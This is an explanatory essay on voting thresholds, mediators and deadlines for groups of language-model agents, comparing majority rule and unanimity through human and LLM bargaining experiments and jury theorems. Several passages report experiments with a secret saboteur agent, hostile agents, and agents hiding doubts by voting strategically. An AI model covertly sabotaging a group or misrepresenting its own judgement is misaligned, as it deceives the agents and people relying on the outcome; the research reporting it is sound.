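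Exploiting a weak partner also takes some calculation. If members know who will propose in each future round, the first proposer can in theory find a partner with nothing to gain from waiting and keep everything. *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (2025) reports that in three-round laboratory games, the first proposer's share did not depend on how predictable the order was, and that divisions became more equal as the games became more complex. A language model that calculates better than a typical participant might be less generous, so the human results may not hold for AI proposers.

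### Compromises that never reached the ballot

In the models so far, a proposer works out what will pass and then offers it. Fuad Ali tested this by having the same language model speak for three different groups, with instructions to earn as many points as possible for whichever group it was representing. One of the three representatives acted as proposer and made the only final offer, which then went to a vote of all three. If it failed, each group received a known fallback payoff. Ali recorded the compromises the representatives asked for, the proposer's offer and the votes.

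GPT-4.1 played 18 games, each under both majority rule and unanimity, with eight plans to choose from. In 12 of the games, the groups' interests conflicted and exactly one plan would have benefited all three groups. The proposer made an opening offer, the others made counteroffers, and the proposer then made a final offer. Ali ran two versions of that last stage. In the first, the proposer saw only which plans the others had named, while in the second it also saw their messages. With two versions, the 12 conflict games produced 24 final votes under each rule.

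| Rule | Offers that passed | Passed offers that cost one group points | Passed offers that benefited all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 15 of 24 | 15 | 0 |
| Unanimity | 2 of 24 | 0 | 2 |

All 15 agreements under majority rule left one group worse off than the fallback, as theory predicts when a proposer needs only one other vote. Requiring all three votes would have blocked them all, assuming the same offers and votes. But under unanimity, most games ended in the fallback, even though each had a plan that would have helped everyone. Proposers put that plan to a final vote only twice in 24 attempts, and the other two representatives never suggested it in their 24 counteroffers. In the other six games, where the groups' interests aligned, the plan that was best for all of them always passed.

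Ali then ran simpler games under unanimity with another model, Qwen3-Next-80B. Each had four plans including the fallback, and two of them benefited everyone. The plan that paid the proposer most cost one group points. Before the offer, that group's representative could publicly ask for a plan. One game had these payoffs:

| Plan | Proposer | Requesting party | Third party | Total | Groups that gain |
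|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 (requested) | 51 | 58 | 60 | 169 | 3 |
| P2 (offered) | 77 | 33 | 71 | 181 | 2 |
| P3 (fallback) | 41 | 42 | 42 | 125 | 0 |
| P4 | 57 | 47 | 50 | 154 | 3 |

The requesting party asked for P1, which would have given it 16 points more than the fallback. The proposer instead offered P2, which would have given that party 9 points less than the fallback. The requesting party voted no, the other two voted yes, and everyone received the fallback. A record of the votes alone would make the requesting party look like the obstacle, although it had suggested a deal that all three had reason to accept.

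The proposer's choice also hurt its own group. It could have offered P4, which paid its group 57 points and left everyone better off. Assuming P4 was certain to pass, offering P2 made sense only if the chance s of its passing satisfied

77s + 41(1 − s) > 57,

which means s had to exceed 44 per cent. In the two experiments with Qwen, representatives voted against every one of the 165 offers that would have cost their group points.

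P2 nevertheless had the highest total, 181 points. Ali's menu allowed no transfers, but if the groups could transfer points, they could adopt P2 and divide the total into 55, 62 and 64, leaving each group better off than under P1. As in Wicksell's proposal, groups could then use the veto to secure compensation instead of blocking the plan.

In the main experiment, Ali ran 60 games with two copies of the proposer in each. In every game, the party facing a loss asked for a plan that benefited everyone. Both copies saw the payoffs, this request and a reminder that the offer needed three yes votes. One copy also saw how many groups would gain under each plan, as in the last column of the table. A plan that benefited everyone reached the ballot and passed in 31 games when the proposer saw these counts, compared with 6 when it did not.

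The increase was 41.7 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from 18.8 to 58.5. In 26 games a mutual gain passed only with the counts, and in one game it passed only without them. The voters never saw the counts and approved every offer that helped all three groups, so the difference came from the proposer's choice. When the proposer offered a mutual gain, it chose the requested plan 17 times and the compromise that gave its own group more 14 times, so the counts did not push it towards one particular compromise.

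In an earlier set of 60 games, agreements rose from 1 to 37, but the copy that saw the counts also received an extra reminder of the threshold. The later experiment gave both copies the reminder, so they differed only in whether they saw the counts. In the game above, seeing the counts didn't help, and the proposer still offered P2.

A random choice among the four plans would have been a mutual gain half the time, so the counts only brought the proposer up to about chance. Without them it did much worse, because it tended to choose the plan with the highest payoff for its own group. The results also don't show that the counts led it to consider votes, since it could succeed by choosing any plan marked with a three. Putting the request straight to a vote would have placed a mutual gain on the ballot in all 60 games. Ali didn't run that version, but it would take little work to test.

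In each study, the same model played every role, the payoffs were known, and there was only one final offer. Ali tested the effect of the counts on binding votes with only one model and only under unanimity, so the effect might differ under majority rule or among agents running on different models. In a policy dispute, someone would also have to estimate which groups each draft would benefit before counting them.

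### Taking turns to propose

Letting every agent propose removes the bottleneck but gives voters a reason to wait. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) adapted the construction-project game of Abdelnabi and colleagues so that five parties took turns proposing for up to 15 rounds. Each proposal covered five issues with four options each, and the first to get four of the five votes became the agreement. One party secretly wanted no agreement, so a proposal usually needed the votes of all four honest parties to pass. Every game had at least one possible deal that met the minimums of all four.

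In the main setting, two of the honest parties had instructions to bargain hard. With reasoning switched on, groups running on Gemini 2.5 Flash reached agreement in 47 per cent of games, and those on Grok 4.1 Fast in about 42 per cent. The honest parties often proposed deals that met all four minimums, but only 9 per cent of these passed with Gemini and 11 per cent with Grok. The hard bargainers rejected most offers that met their own minimum, and one agent wrote in round 8 that it was "way too early to settle".

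Ali's voters could not gain by waiting, because a failed vote ended the game, whereas here a no vote brought another proposal, possibly a better one. Instructions to bargain hard explain part of the difference, and so does the choice of model. Under the same rules, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached agreement in 94.5 per cent of games and hardly ever accepted a deal below its minimum.

Sarker and colleagues also let agents keep trust scores for one another from game to game. The agents usually identified the saboteur within a few games, but the scores alone did not significantly increase agreement. Instructions on how to use the scores when proposing and voting raised Grok's agreement rate by up to 23 percentage points in a setting with one hard bargainer. The same instructions worked less well when the scores were fixed at neutral, so the agents needed both the information and the instructions.

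### Coalitions that grow around a compromise

Another approach is to build support for a draft before the vote. In the model in *United for Change* (Elkind, Grossi and colleagues, 2020), each agent backs a text it prefers to the fallback, and agents that back the same text form a coalition. Because agents want to be on the winning side, they will move to a text they like less if it has more support and they still prefer it to the fallback. Coalitions can also merge or unite around a new compromise, without any members who object. The process succeeds if it finds a text with the widest possible support and all of that text's supporters join its coalition.

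When the agents disagree about one number, the process will find a most popular text if coalitions can join one another. When they disagree along two or more dimensions, the process may also need new compromise texts. Compromises between two coalitions at a time are always enough if the dimensions are continuous and the agents can propose any point. For a list of d yes-or-no clauses, a compromise may have to involve at least d coalitions at once.

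The draft with the most support against the fallback is not necessarily a good one, because choosing by support favours small changes to the fallback. In the retention dispute, periods from 56 to 64 days have the widest support, because all six agents that want a shorter period prefer them to the 65-day fallback. If every agent begins by backing its own ideal, the six could all end up supporting 60 days. Yet 40 days would beat 60 by four votes to two, with the agent that wants 50 days indifferent.

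Finding a popular text can also be difficult. *Complexity of Deliberative Coalition Formation* (Elkind, Ghosh and Goldberg, 2022) proves that with yes-or-no clauses, even deciding whether some text would get unanimous support is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. The number of steps can also grow exponentially when coalitions compromise two at a time. This is less of a problem for a small group. Twenty clauses allow about a million texts, and a computer could check them all against seven agents' ideals in seconds, although learning those ideals is harder.

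### Mediators

Elkind, Grossi and colleagues did not specify where the compromise texts would come from. Briman and colleagues added a mediator that suggests a text to two coalitions at a time. It turns each coalition's sentence into an embedding, a list of 512 numbers that represents the sentence's estimated meaning, and then averages the two embeddings, giving the larger coalition more weight. The same average can be worked out for single numbers. If a coalition of three wants 40 days and a single agent wants 20, the result is (3 × 40 + 20)/4 = 35 days.

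The mediator needs a language model to turn an average of embeddings into a sentence. Briman and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for ten sentences combining the two coalitions' texts and chose the one whose embedding was closest to the average. Each agent then voted by distance, and those in favour formed a new coalition. The process stopped when a coalition contained a majority of all agents. The sentences were about ways to deal with global warming and had at most 15 words each.

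| Mediator's method | Mean rounds to a majority |
|---|---|
| Best of ten sentences, first prompt | 4.8 |
| Best of ten sentences, second prompt | 5.1 |
| Best of ten sentences, third prompt | 5.5 |
| One combined sentence | 7.5 |
| A random sentence | 41.8 |

Most of the improvement over random text came from simply asking for a combined sentence. Choosing the best of ten saved another two or three rounds, and the exact wording of the prompt mattered less. Briman and colleagues report the same pattern with GPT-3 Davinci and GPT-4o mini. All these models are old, though, and current ones might write better compromises without any selection.

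The simulation favours the mediator in two ways. Briman and colleagues assume that the mediator has access to every agent's ideal, and it searches for sentences using the same kind of distance that determines the votes. No agent read a sentence and decided whether to accept it. A sentence could be close to the average because it is vague, and agents bound by the rule might reject it for that reason. Longer texts could also contain contradictory clauses.

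Briman and colleagues also simulated only a simple majority, although their model allows for higher thresholds. How quickly the mediator found a majority is weak evidence of how it would perform under unanimity. It could stop as soon as it had enough agents on one side of a dispute, whereas a unanimous text would also have to satisfy the agents furthest from the average. Better drafting can't produce a unanimous text where none exists, as with the retention period alone.

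Under another rule, agents could leave a coalition only if enough of its members approved the new text. Coalitions that followed this rule produced texts closer to their members' ideals. But when agents also voted strictly by how close a text was to their ideal, some runs produced no majority even after 10,000 rounds. Allowing agents to occasionally accept a text slightly worse for them than the fallback prevented this, but they then lost the protection that a no vote gives them.

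A mediator may also have trouble learning what agents want, because they have reason to hide it. A buyer who admits to needing something urgently may have to pay more. Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, avoided part of this problem by bringing in the mediator only after the parties had a deal. In their experiment, 344 people negotiated in pairs over the sale of a web domain. In half of the conditions, GPT-4.1 then interviewed the buyer and the seller separately and drafted a replacement agreement, which took effect only if both accepted it.

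The original deal was the fallback, and each party could veto any change. Once the price was settled, a buyer could reveal an urgent deadline without giving the seller a way to raise the price. Pairs accepted the new agreement 87 per cent of the time, and people who had used the mediator rated their satisfaction with the final deal 0.74 points higher on a seven-point scale. Some of that difference in satisfaction could come from the interview itself, since the other pairs had nothing comparable. The acceptance rate is still notable because in an earlier study of negotiation software, only 21 of 163 pairs with room for improvement reached a better deal, although those pairs had to reopen negotiations themselves.

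Yang and Nyarko's mediator drafted binding terms, whereas the Habermas Machine drafts statements of opinion for groups of people. The mediator rarely changed the price but added other terms, which people's own agreements almost never contained. In the retention dispute, once a majority had adopted 16 days, any longer period would be worse for the 10-day agent and any shorter one worse for the other six. A mediator that needed everyone's consent could therefore improve the agreement only by adding something else, such as storage credits or a longer notice period.

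## Stricter rules, delay and deadlock

A text that everyone accepts usually takes longer to find than one that suits a bare majority, and a group may never find it. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock used this point in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962) to make a classic argument for less-than-unanimous rules. Miller and Vanberg explain the argument and test part of it in *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*.

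Buchanan and Tullock imagined a member choosing a voting rule before it knows which side it will be on in future disputes. The member faces two kinds of cost. External costs are its losses from decisions that go against its interests. They are highest if any one member can decide alone, and fall to zero under unanimity. Decision costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement. They rise with the threshold because more members must agree and each has more reason to hold out for a better deal. The best threshold minimizes the total of the two costs.

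For a simple numerical example of both curves, suppose each of seven agents votes yes on any draft with probability 0.8, independently of the others, and the group votes on new drafts until one passes.

| Votes needed | Chance that a draft passes | Average number of drafts | Chance that a given agent opposed the draft that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96.7% | 1.03 | 18.6% |
| 5 | 85.2% | 1.17 | 15.4% |
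| 6 | 57.7% | 1.73 | 9.1% |
| 7 | 21.0% | 4.77 | 0% |

If an agent loses L when it is outvoted and c with each vote, its expected loss is L times the last column plus c times the third. A four-vote rule minimizes this loss when L is less than about 4 times c, a five-vote rule when L is 4 to 9 times c, a six-vote rule when L is 9 to 33 times c, and unanimity when L is higher.

### What a round costs software

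AI agents can finish a round of voting in seconds or minutes, so c is often small, which favours higher thresholds than a human committee would choose. But long discussions can become expensive. If n agents each write a message of m tokens (the word fragments that language models process) in every round, and each rereads the whole discussion before writing, then after R rounds they will have read

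n²m × R(R − 1)/2

tokens. For seven agents writing 300 tokens each, that is 147,000 tokens over five rounds and about 1.5 million over fifteen. Summaries reduce the cost, though an agent that sees only a summary may lose track of who has already conceded what.

*Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* identifies a bottleneck in systems where each round lasts until the slowest agent has answered. Under a four-vote rule, software could close the ballot as soon as four yes votes arrived, but a unanimous decision always has to wait for the slowest agent's vote.

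External costs are high when the text governs decisions that nobody can reverse, such as deleting logs. They are lower when the agents have similar goals, because few drafts that pass will then harm anyone.

### The cost of keeping a bad fallback

Buchanan and Tullock count external costs only from decisions that change the status quo, so unanimity appears to have none even when the status quo is bad. In the retention dispute, no agent is outvoted under unanimity, but blocking the move from 65 days to 40 leaves the average agent 9.3 days further from its ideal. Agents that want a change are also worse off for every round of bargaining in which the fallback applies, so c is larger for them than the computing bill alone.

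The economist Joel Guttman objected in 1998 that unanimity can block a project that would greatly benefit a majority while slightly harming a minority. Miller and Vanberg reply, essentially as Wicksell did, that compensation could in principle win the minority's consent. But the two sides would have to bargain over the compensation, and Buchanan and Tullock expected that kind of bargaining to be slow.

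### Human groups under majority and unanimity

A higher threshold produces more failed votes even if nobody behaves differently, as in the table. Buchanan and Tullock predicted that people would also be less willing to accept a given offer under unanimity, because a veto lets them hold out for a better one. It was also plausible that they would be more willing, since a voter might not want to be the one who blocks a deal.

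Miller and Vanberg tested the prediction with 48 students at Oxford, half under each rule. Groups of three divided £20, which shrank by 10 per cent after each failed vote. Every student proposed a division and all three voted on each proposal. The software then chose one proposal at random, and only the vote on that proposal counted. In the first round, 87 per cent of proposals passed under majority rule and 70 per cent under unanimity.

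The standard bargaining model predicts that members will accept about 30 per cent of the money. Students rejected 64 per cent of offers at that level under unanimity and 48 per cent under majority rule. The voting rule made no difference for better offers. Miller and Vanberg suggest that rejecting an offer is riskier under majority rule because the next proposer may leave that member out, whereas under unanimity every proposer has to include everyone.

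Only 22 rejections under unanimity could be followed into the next round. The rejected offers averaged 28 per cent, and the next offers to the same members averaged 32 per cent. But the money had shrunk by a tenth, so the second offer was worth less than 29 per cent of the original sum. Holding out would have gained these members almost nothing, while the other two members' combined share would have fallen from 72 to about 61 per cent of the original sum.

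Unanimity did protect people from being left out. In the last ten games under majority rule, more than three quarters of proposals gave one member nothing. Under unanimity, almost all proposals gave each member at least 30 per cent.

Miller and Vanberg (2014) then compared groups of three and seven in *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining*. Their experiment had 101 participants, and half the money disappeared after each failed vote. The table shows the share of first-round proposals that passed.

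| Rule | Groups of three | Groups of seven |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 88% | 75% |
| Unanimity | 74% | 67% |

Arithmetic alone doesn't explain the drop under majority rule. If each member is more likely than not to accept a proposal, and members decide independently, a larger odd-numbered group should reach a majority more often. Miller and Vanberg found that proposers in larger groups demanded more relative to an equal share, and that many members rejected offers below an equal share.

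Buchanan and Tullock had also expected the extra difficulty of reaching agreement under unanimity to grow with group size, but the gap between the rules was smaller in the large groups (8 percentage points) than in the small ones (14). If members had accepted proposals independently and at the same rate in small and large groups, only about 40 per cent of proposals would have passed unanimously in groups of seven. But votes on the same proposal may not be independent, because an equal split can satisfy everyone at once. The estimates are imprecise because there were only eight sessions, and the effect of unanimity was only marginally significant after allowing for differences between sessions.

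*Voting rules in multilateral bargaining* (Tremewan and Vanberg, 2018) bears on whether groups without formal turns avoid the delay. Its 105 participants, in groups of three, could propose and accept divisions of a sum of money whenever they liked by clicking on points in a triangle, each of which stood for a different division. A deal became final once enough members had stayed on the same point for five seconds. The sum started at €30 and shrank by 10 per cent every ten seconds.

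| | Majority | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to agree | 8.3 seconds | 24.0 seconds |
| Games settled within 20 seconds | 93% | 66% |
| Average loss from delay | 4% | 15% |

Unanimity was still slower, so formal rounds cannot be the only cause of delay. This is relevant to AI agents that exchange messages freely before they vote. *Legislative bargaining with costly communication* reports that groups talked longer under unanimity even when every second of discussion before a proposal raised the chance that the game would end without one.

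In Tremewan and Vanberg's experiment, 90 per cent of unanimity games ended in an equal three-way split, whereas 72 per cent of majority games left one person with nothing. The average member received 32 per cent of the original sum under majority rule and 28 per cent under unanimity. Majority rule is therefore the better choice for someone who cares only about the average, though a person who could not afford to leave with nothing might accept the delay under unanimity.

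### When waiting pays

When waiting would increase the total to be divided, a rule that settles quickly can be more wasteful than a slower one. Suppose three members can divide 80 credits now, or 100 in one final round with a randomly chosen proposer. Each member can expect 33.3 credits on average from waiting. Under majority rule, the current proposer can offer one other member just over 33 credits for its vote and keep nearly 47, so it settles immediately and the group loses 20 credits. Under unanimity, the proposer would need both other votes and would keep only about 13 credits, so it waits.

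*Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty* tests this idea in the laboratory and finds strong support for the prediction that majority rule can lead groups to agree too early, while unanimity does not. Groups under majority rule also delayed more often than the theory predicted. A drafting group could face the same choice between agreeing now and waiting if a security test or legal opinion due soon would allow it to write a better clause.

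### Three agents dividing goods

*RoundTable* (Cho, Shu and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct comparison of voting rules among language-model agents dividing benefits. Three GPT-4o-mini agents divided three goods, with 100 units of each. Each agent preferred a different good and was told to maximise its own utility, a score calculated from the amounts it received.

The agents began with no allocation. In each of ten rounds, they exchanged messages and could propose allocations, and then they voted. The candidates were each agent's latest proposal and the current allocation, if there was one. If no candidate got enough votes, the previous result stayed in place. Cho and colleagues ran 100 games under each rule.

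| Measure | Unanimity | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Total utility after three rounds, share of maximum | 33.9% | 79.9% |
| Total utility after ten rounds, share of maximum | 48.5% | 79.6% |
| Fairness: lowest utility as a share of the highest | 88.0% | 64.0% |
| Rounds that left the old result in place | 93.0% | 71.3% |

Giving each agent a third of every good would have produced about 63 per cent of the maximum total, more than groups under unanimity achieved on average. These groups had little to lose by agreeing to an equal split, since the starting allocation gave them nothing.

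Unanimity's higher fairness score reflects a more equal split among the agents, but even the worst-off agent probably got less than under majority rule. With three agents, the lowest utility cannot exceed a third of the total, so under unanimity it averaged at most 16.2 per cent of the maximum total. A rough calculation from the averages puts it between 19 and 22 per cent under majority rule.

The ballot made unanimity especially difficult because each agent could vote for only one proposal, and all three had to choose the same one. Suppose that each agent would accept any of three proposals and chooses one at random. All three will choose the same proposal only 11 per cent of the time, while at least two will do so 78 per cent of the time. If these agents instead voted yes or no on any one of the proposals, it would pass unanimously. The experiment therefore overstates how much a unanimity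 rule would hinder a group that votes on one draft at a time. Ali's groups did vote that way and still missed most of the mutual gains available under unanimity, though the shortfall came mainly from the proposer.

The effect of group size fits the earlier arithmetic on rounding. Under majority rule, groups of three reached 79.6 per cent of the maximum, groups of four 65.0 per cent and groups of five 74.6 per cent. Cho and colleagues attribute the poor result for groups of four to their needing three votes, as groups of five do, with one fewer agent to cast them.

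GPT-4o-mini is an old and comparatively weak model. In smaller tests under majority rule, GPT-4o reached 91.0 per cent and Llama 3.1 70B reached 96.7 per cent. Cho and colleagues did not test those models under unanimity, so it is unclear whether better models would close the gap between the rules.

### Agreement with nothing at stake

Conflicting interests can explain some of these failures, but agents can also fail to agree when they have no stake in the result. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, gave each agent a random whole number from 0 to 50 and asked the group to settle on one of those numbers. No agent gained more from one number than another. In each round, the agents proposed numbers, explained their choices and voted on whether to stop.

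The game stopped when at least two thirds of the agents voted to stop, and it timed out after 50 rounds. A run counted as valid agreement only if every agent had the same number when the game stopped and that number was one of the starting values. Groups reached valid agreement in 41.6 per cent of 600 runs without hostile agents.

| Condition | Valid agreement |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 15.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.4% |
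| Groups of four | 46.6% |
| Groups of sixteen | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-14B, warned about possible hostile agents | 59.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, no warning | 75.4% |

The group-size figures combine both models. Removing the warning also halved the time that Qwen3-14B groups took to converge, though neither set of groups contained hostile agents. When Berdoz and colleagues added hostile agents to groups of eight honest ones, agreement became even less common. Most failures were timeouts, and groups rarely settled on an invalid number.

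Berdoz and colleagues did not vary the threshold, so their results do not show that a two-thirds rule causes deadlock. The two-thirds vote only stopped the game, while success required all honest agents to choose the same number. Some of the failed games might have ended in agreement if a simple majority had been enough to settle the number.

By contrast, *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* reports that agents using consensus rules needed only one or two rounds on questions with known answers. Agents choosing an arbitrary number have no correct answer to converge on. When any of several texts would be acceptable, a designer can have software pick one at random and put only that text to a vote.

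### Newer models

Agents running on more recent models can still fail to agree. In *Diversity Without Fidelity* (Andric, 2026), five agents negotiated a regulation for up to 15 turns, using models that included GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2. On each turn, one agent chose to support, oppose, concede, counter or leave. Every prompt included a statement that an authority would decide any unresolved issues at the end. Instead of applying a voting threshold, software counted a run as an agreement if at least two parties kept conceding near the end, or if nearly all the closing moves were supportive.

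When agents kept no private notes on the negotiation, 314 of 315 runs ended without agreement. Turning on the models' reasoning modes did not help, and GPT-5.2 with reasoning made a counterproposal on every turn. When agents kept private notes on concessions, open issues and the other parties, 141 of 180 runs ended in agreement. In a test with Gemini, giving the agents a ready-made summary of concessions had no such effect.

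Letting the authority decide could have been reasonable, since it carried no stated penalty. But simple programs that conceded more as the deadline approached reached agreement in 14 of 15 runs of one scenario, so the setting did not make deadlock inevitable. Andric's results suggest that a drafting system should have each agent update its own record of concessions and unresolved clauses before its turn. They don't show how these records would affect votes under different thresholds.

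In the construction-project negotiations run by Sarker and colleagues, which required four of five votes, GPT-5.4-Mini with reasoning reached agreement in 95.5 per cent of games, about twice the rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4-Mini reached agreement in 99.5 per cent, but about two thirds of those agreements included a party that had accepted less than its stated minimum. In Buchanan and Tullock's terms, those groups had low decision costs because some agents accepted losses that their votes could have prevented. A designer should therefore check what each agent gave up before treating a high agreement rate as a success.

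### Deadlines and round limits

A round limit turns delay into failure, and it affects strict rules more than lenient ones. In the earlier calculation, where each agent accepts a draft with probability 0.8, a group limited to five drafts fails to agree 31 per cent of the time under unanimity, 1.4 per cent of the time when six votes are required, and almost never when four or five are. In *RoundTable*, seven extra rounds raised total utility by nearly 15 percentage points under unanimity but made almost no difference under majority rule. A comparison of voting rules at a single round limit therefore partly measures the effect of the limit.

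More time helps only if agents might accept a later draft. The 70-day agent will reject any shorter retention period in round 100, just as it did in round 1. More rounds can also give agents a reason to wait. In Sarker and colleagues' main setting, groups running on Gemini or Grok with reasoning took between 12 and 13 of the 15 rounds on average when they reached agreement. A ten-round limit might have prevented many of those deals, or it might have made the agents settle earlier. The experiment did not vary the limit, so its results don't show which would have happened.

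Software can instead stop a discussion when it no longer produces anything new. Cho and colleagues found that over ten rounds, messages grew 84 per cent longer and became about 90 per cent similar to those of the previous round. Stopping rules based on the agents' language halved the number of rounds and slightly improved the results. But under unanimity, repetition could also mean that one agent is still considering an offer the others have accepted, so it is sensible to hold a final vote on the leading draft before stopping.

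Another option is to lower the threshold at the deadline. *L-MAD* (2026), a study of agents debating legal questions, requires unanimity at first but accepts a majority of more than 66 per cent at the turn limit to prevent deadlock. That suits agents trying to find a correct answer. But when interests conflict, agents that expect to win the final vote can wait for it, so its expected result becomes the fallback if earlier rounds fail to produce agreement.

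Suppose the retention dispute starts under a unanimity rule and ends with a simple majority vote that everyone expects to produce 40 days. No other period can then pass unanimously, because any change from 40 days would move some agents further from their ideals. Storage credits would not help either, since 40 days already gives the smallest total distance from the seven agents' ideals.

If the agents instead expect the 10-day agent to control the final ballot and pass a 16-day draft, they could gain from an early compromise. Moving from 16 days to 40 would take the draft a total of 40 days further from the ideals of the agents at 10 and 20 days, and a total of 100 days closer to those of the other five. If storage credits compensated the two losers, all seven could accept 40 days before the threshold fell.

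## When votes are evidence about which text is correct

Compensation can settle a conflict of interests, but it doesn't help when agents want the same thing and disagree about the facts. Suppose seven agents review an incident report before their company publishes it. They all want to publish it only if it contains no false statements, and each has checked different logs. If the vote fails, the company publishes nothing. The voting threshold determines how often the group publishes a report with errors and how often it holds back an accurate one.

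Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem assumes that each voter picks the correct one of two options with the same probability p, that p is greater than one half, and that the voters' errors are independent. A majority of an odd-numbered group is then more likely to be right than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100 per cent as the group grows. If p is 0.7, the majority is right 78.4 per cent of the time with three voters and 87.4 per cent with seven. If p is below one half, the majority becomes more likely to be wrong as the group grows.

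Independence is a demanding condition. Once we know whether the report is sound, learning that one agent made a mistake must not change the probability that another did too. Agents that read the same misleading log entry would violate this condition.

Under these assumptions, the strength of the evidence depends on the winning margin and not on the share of the vote. According to *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026), a majority that leads by d votes is right with probability

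1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵈ).

If each agent is right 70 per cent of the time (p = 0.7), a four-to-three vote is no more reliable than one agent's opinion, because three votes on each side cancel out. A two-thirds majority is right 70 per cent of the time if the vote is two to one, 92.7 per cent if it is six to three, and 99.98 per cent if it is twenty to ten. Meeting the same percentage threshold is therefore much weaker evidence in a small group than in a large one.

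### Two kinds of mistake

Condorcet's theorem uses one error rate, but a reviewer may be much better at recognising a sound draft than at catching a flaw. Suppose that each of the seven agents wrongly rejects a sound draft 5 per cent of the time and wrongly approves an unsound one 30 per cent of the time, and that their errors are independent.

| Votes needed | Sound drafts that pass | Unsound drafts that pass |
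|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99.98% | 12.6% |
| 5 | 99.6% | 2.9% |
| 6 | 95.6% | 0.4% |
| 7 | 69.8% | 0.02% |

Unanimity blocks three sound drafts in ten, because the chance that all seven agents avoid a false alarm is 0.95⁷, or about 70%. It lets through about one unsound draft in 4,600. If sound and unsound drafts are equally common, five votes is the best threshold when passing an unsound draft is as bad as blocking a sound one. Six is best when passing an unsound draft is between about 1.6 and 72 times as bad, and unanimity is best only above that range.

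The case for unanimity is even weaker when reviewers are more accurate. If each agent misjudged a draft only 5 per cent of the time, a simple majority would let through only 0.02 per cent of unsound drafts, but requiring all seven votes would still block 30 per cent of sound ones.

### Voting as if the others were right

These calculations assume that each agent votes according to its own evidence. Feddersen and Pesendorfer, in *Convicting the Innocent* (1998), showed why a rational juror might not vote that way when conviction must be unanimous. One juror's vote changes the verdict only if all the others vote to convict. In the incident review, an agent that has found a small discrepancy could reason that its no vote matters only if its six colleagues all approve, and that their evidence would then outweigh its own, so it should approve too.

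If every agent reasoned this way all the time, the six other yes votes would contain no evidence, and the argument would collapse. In the model's equilibrium, agents with doubts vote yes with some probability s. Suppose that each agent's evidence is right 70 per cent of the time, that sound and unsound drafts are equally common, and that both mistakes cost the same. A doubtful agent has no reason to prefer either vote when

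((0.7 + 0.3s) / (0.3 + 0.7s))⁶ = 0.7/0.3,

which gives s ≈ 0.70. The left side is how strongly six yes votes favour a sound draft, and the right side is how strongly the agent's own evidence counts against it.

| Rule | How agents vote | Sound drafts blocked | Unsound drafts passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | On their own evidence | 12.6% | 12.6% |
| Unanimity | On their own evidence | 91.8% | 0.02% |
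| Unanimity | Strategically | 48.3% | 19.2% |

Strategic voting makes unanimity less obstructive, but both error rates are then higher than under simple majority. As the group grows, the two rates approach about 47 and 23 per cent under unanimity, but both approach zero under majority rule. Majority rule avoids the problem in this example because an agent's vote is decisive only when the others split three to three. Their evidence then cancels out, so the agent should follow its own.

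Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested the theory on groups of three or six people, with and without discussion before the vote. Under unanimity, a large fraction of participants voted for the equivalent of conviction even when their private information pointed to innocence, roughly as the theory predicts. But groups made fewer wrongful "convictions" under unanimity than under majority rule, the opposite of what Feddersen and Pesendorfer expected, possibly because a single participant who follows their private information can block a unanimous decision even if everyone else votes strategically.

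*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 1997) changes the jury model either to let jurors communicate before voting or to let a divided jury end in a mistrial. Under general conditions, it is then an equilibrium for each juror to vote according to their own evidence, and unanimity produces fewer errors than any other rule.

A drafting group can do the equivalent of declaring a mistrial by sending the report back for another check whenever the agents disagree. If each agent's evidence is right 70 per cent of the time, a unanimous vote in either direction would be correct 99.7 per cent of the time. But only about 8 per cent of ballots would be unanimous, so the group would need twelve rounds on average, each with fresh evidence, which rerunning the same models on the same logs would not provide.

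Agents also need to know the threshold to vote strategically in this way. An easy precaution is to ask each agent only whether it found an error and have software apply the threshold afterwards.

### Majority rule with an optional veto

Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe tested a ballot that separates a veto from an ordinary no vote. This separation also reduces the need for strategic voting. Under unanimity, a voter with a mild doubt has a reason to hide it, because any no vote blocks the draft. If an ordinary no vote only counts toward a majority, the voter can report the doubt honestly, and the count can combine everyone's evidence. An agent that the draft would harm whatever the facts are can still veto it.

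The same ballot could help agents whose evidence varies in strength. Suppose each agent reading an unsound report has a 20 per cent chance of finding proof that a statement is false, a 50 per cent chance of finding only grounds for doubt, and a 30 per cent chance of finding nothing wrong. If agents with proof vote no, a simple majority passes 12.6 per cent of unsound reports. If they veto instead, 5.1 per cent pass. The veto doesn't change how many sound reports pass, as long as agents never mistake a doubt for proof.

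That last condition may be hard to meet. If each agent vetoed 5 per cent of sound drafts, the group would reject about 30 per cent of them, as it did under unanimity. Requiring an agent to quote the statement it considers false before it can veto would make unfounded vetoes easier to detect.

### Seven rules for questions with known answers

*Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compared decision rules on tests with known answers. Three agents with different expert personas discussed each question. All three ran on the same model, either Llama 3 8B or the larger Llama 3 70B. Under the three consensus rules, agents took turns agreeing or disagreeing with the current answer until enough of them accepted it. Under the four voting rules, they discussed the question for three rounds and then voted on their final answers by picking one, ranking them, dividing points among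 them or approving as many as they liked.

With the 8B model, voting scored 13.2 percentage points higher than consensus on reasoning tests, and consensus scored 2.8 points higher on knowledge tests. Each score in the table is an average over three tests. The voting averages leave out approval voting, which often failed to produce a decision.

| Rule | Knowledge, 8B | Reasoning, 8B | Knowledge, 70B | Reasoning, 70B |
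|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority consensus | 40.6 | 43.6 | 58.3 | 66.5 |
| Two-thirds consensus | 40.2 | 43.4 | 58.5 | 64.9 |
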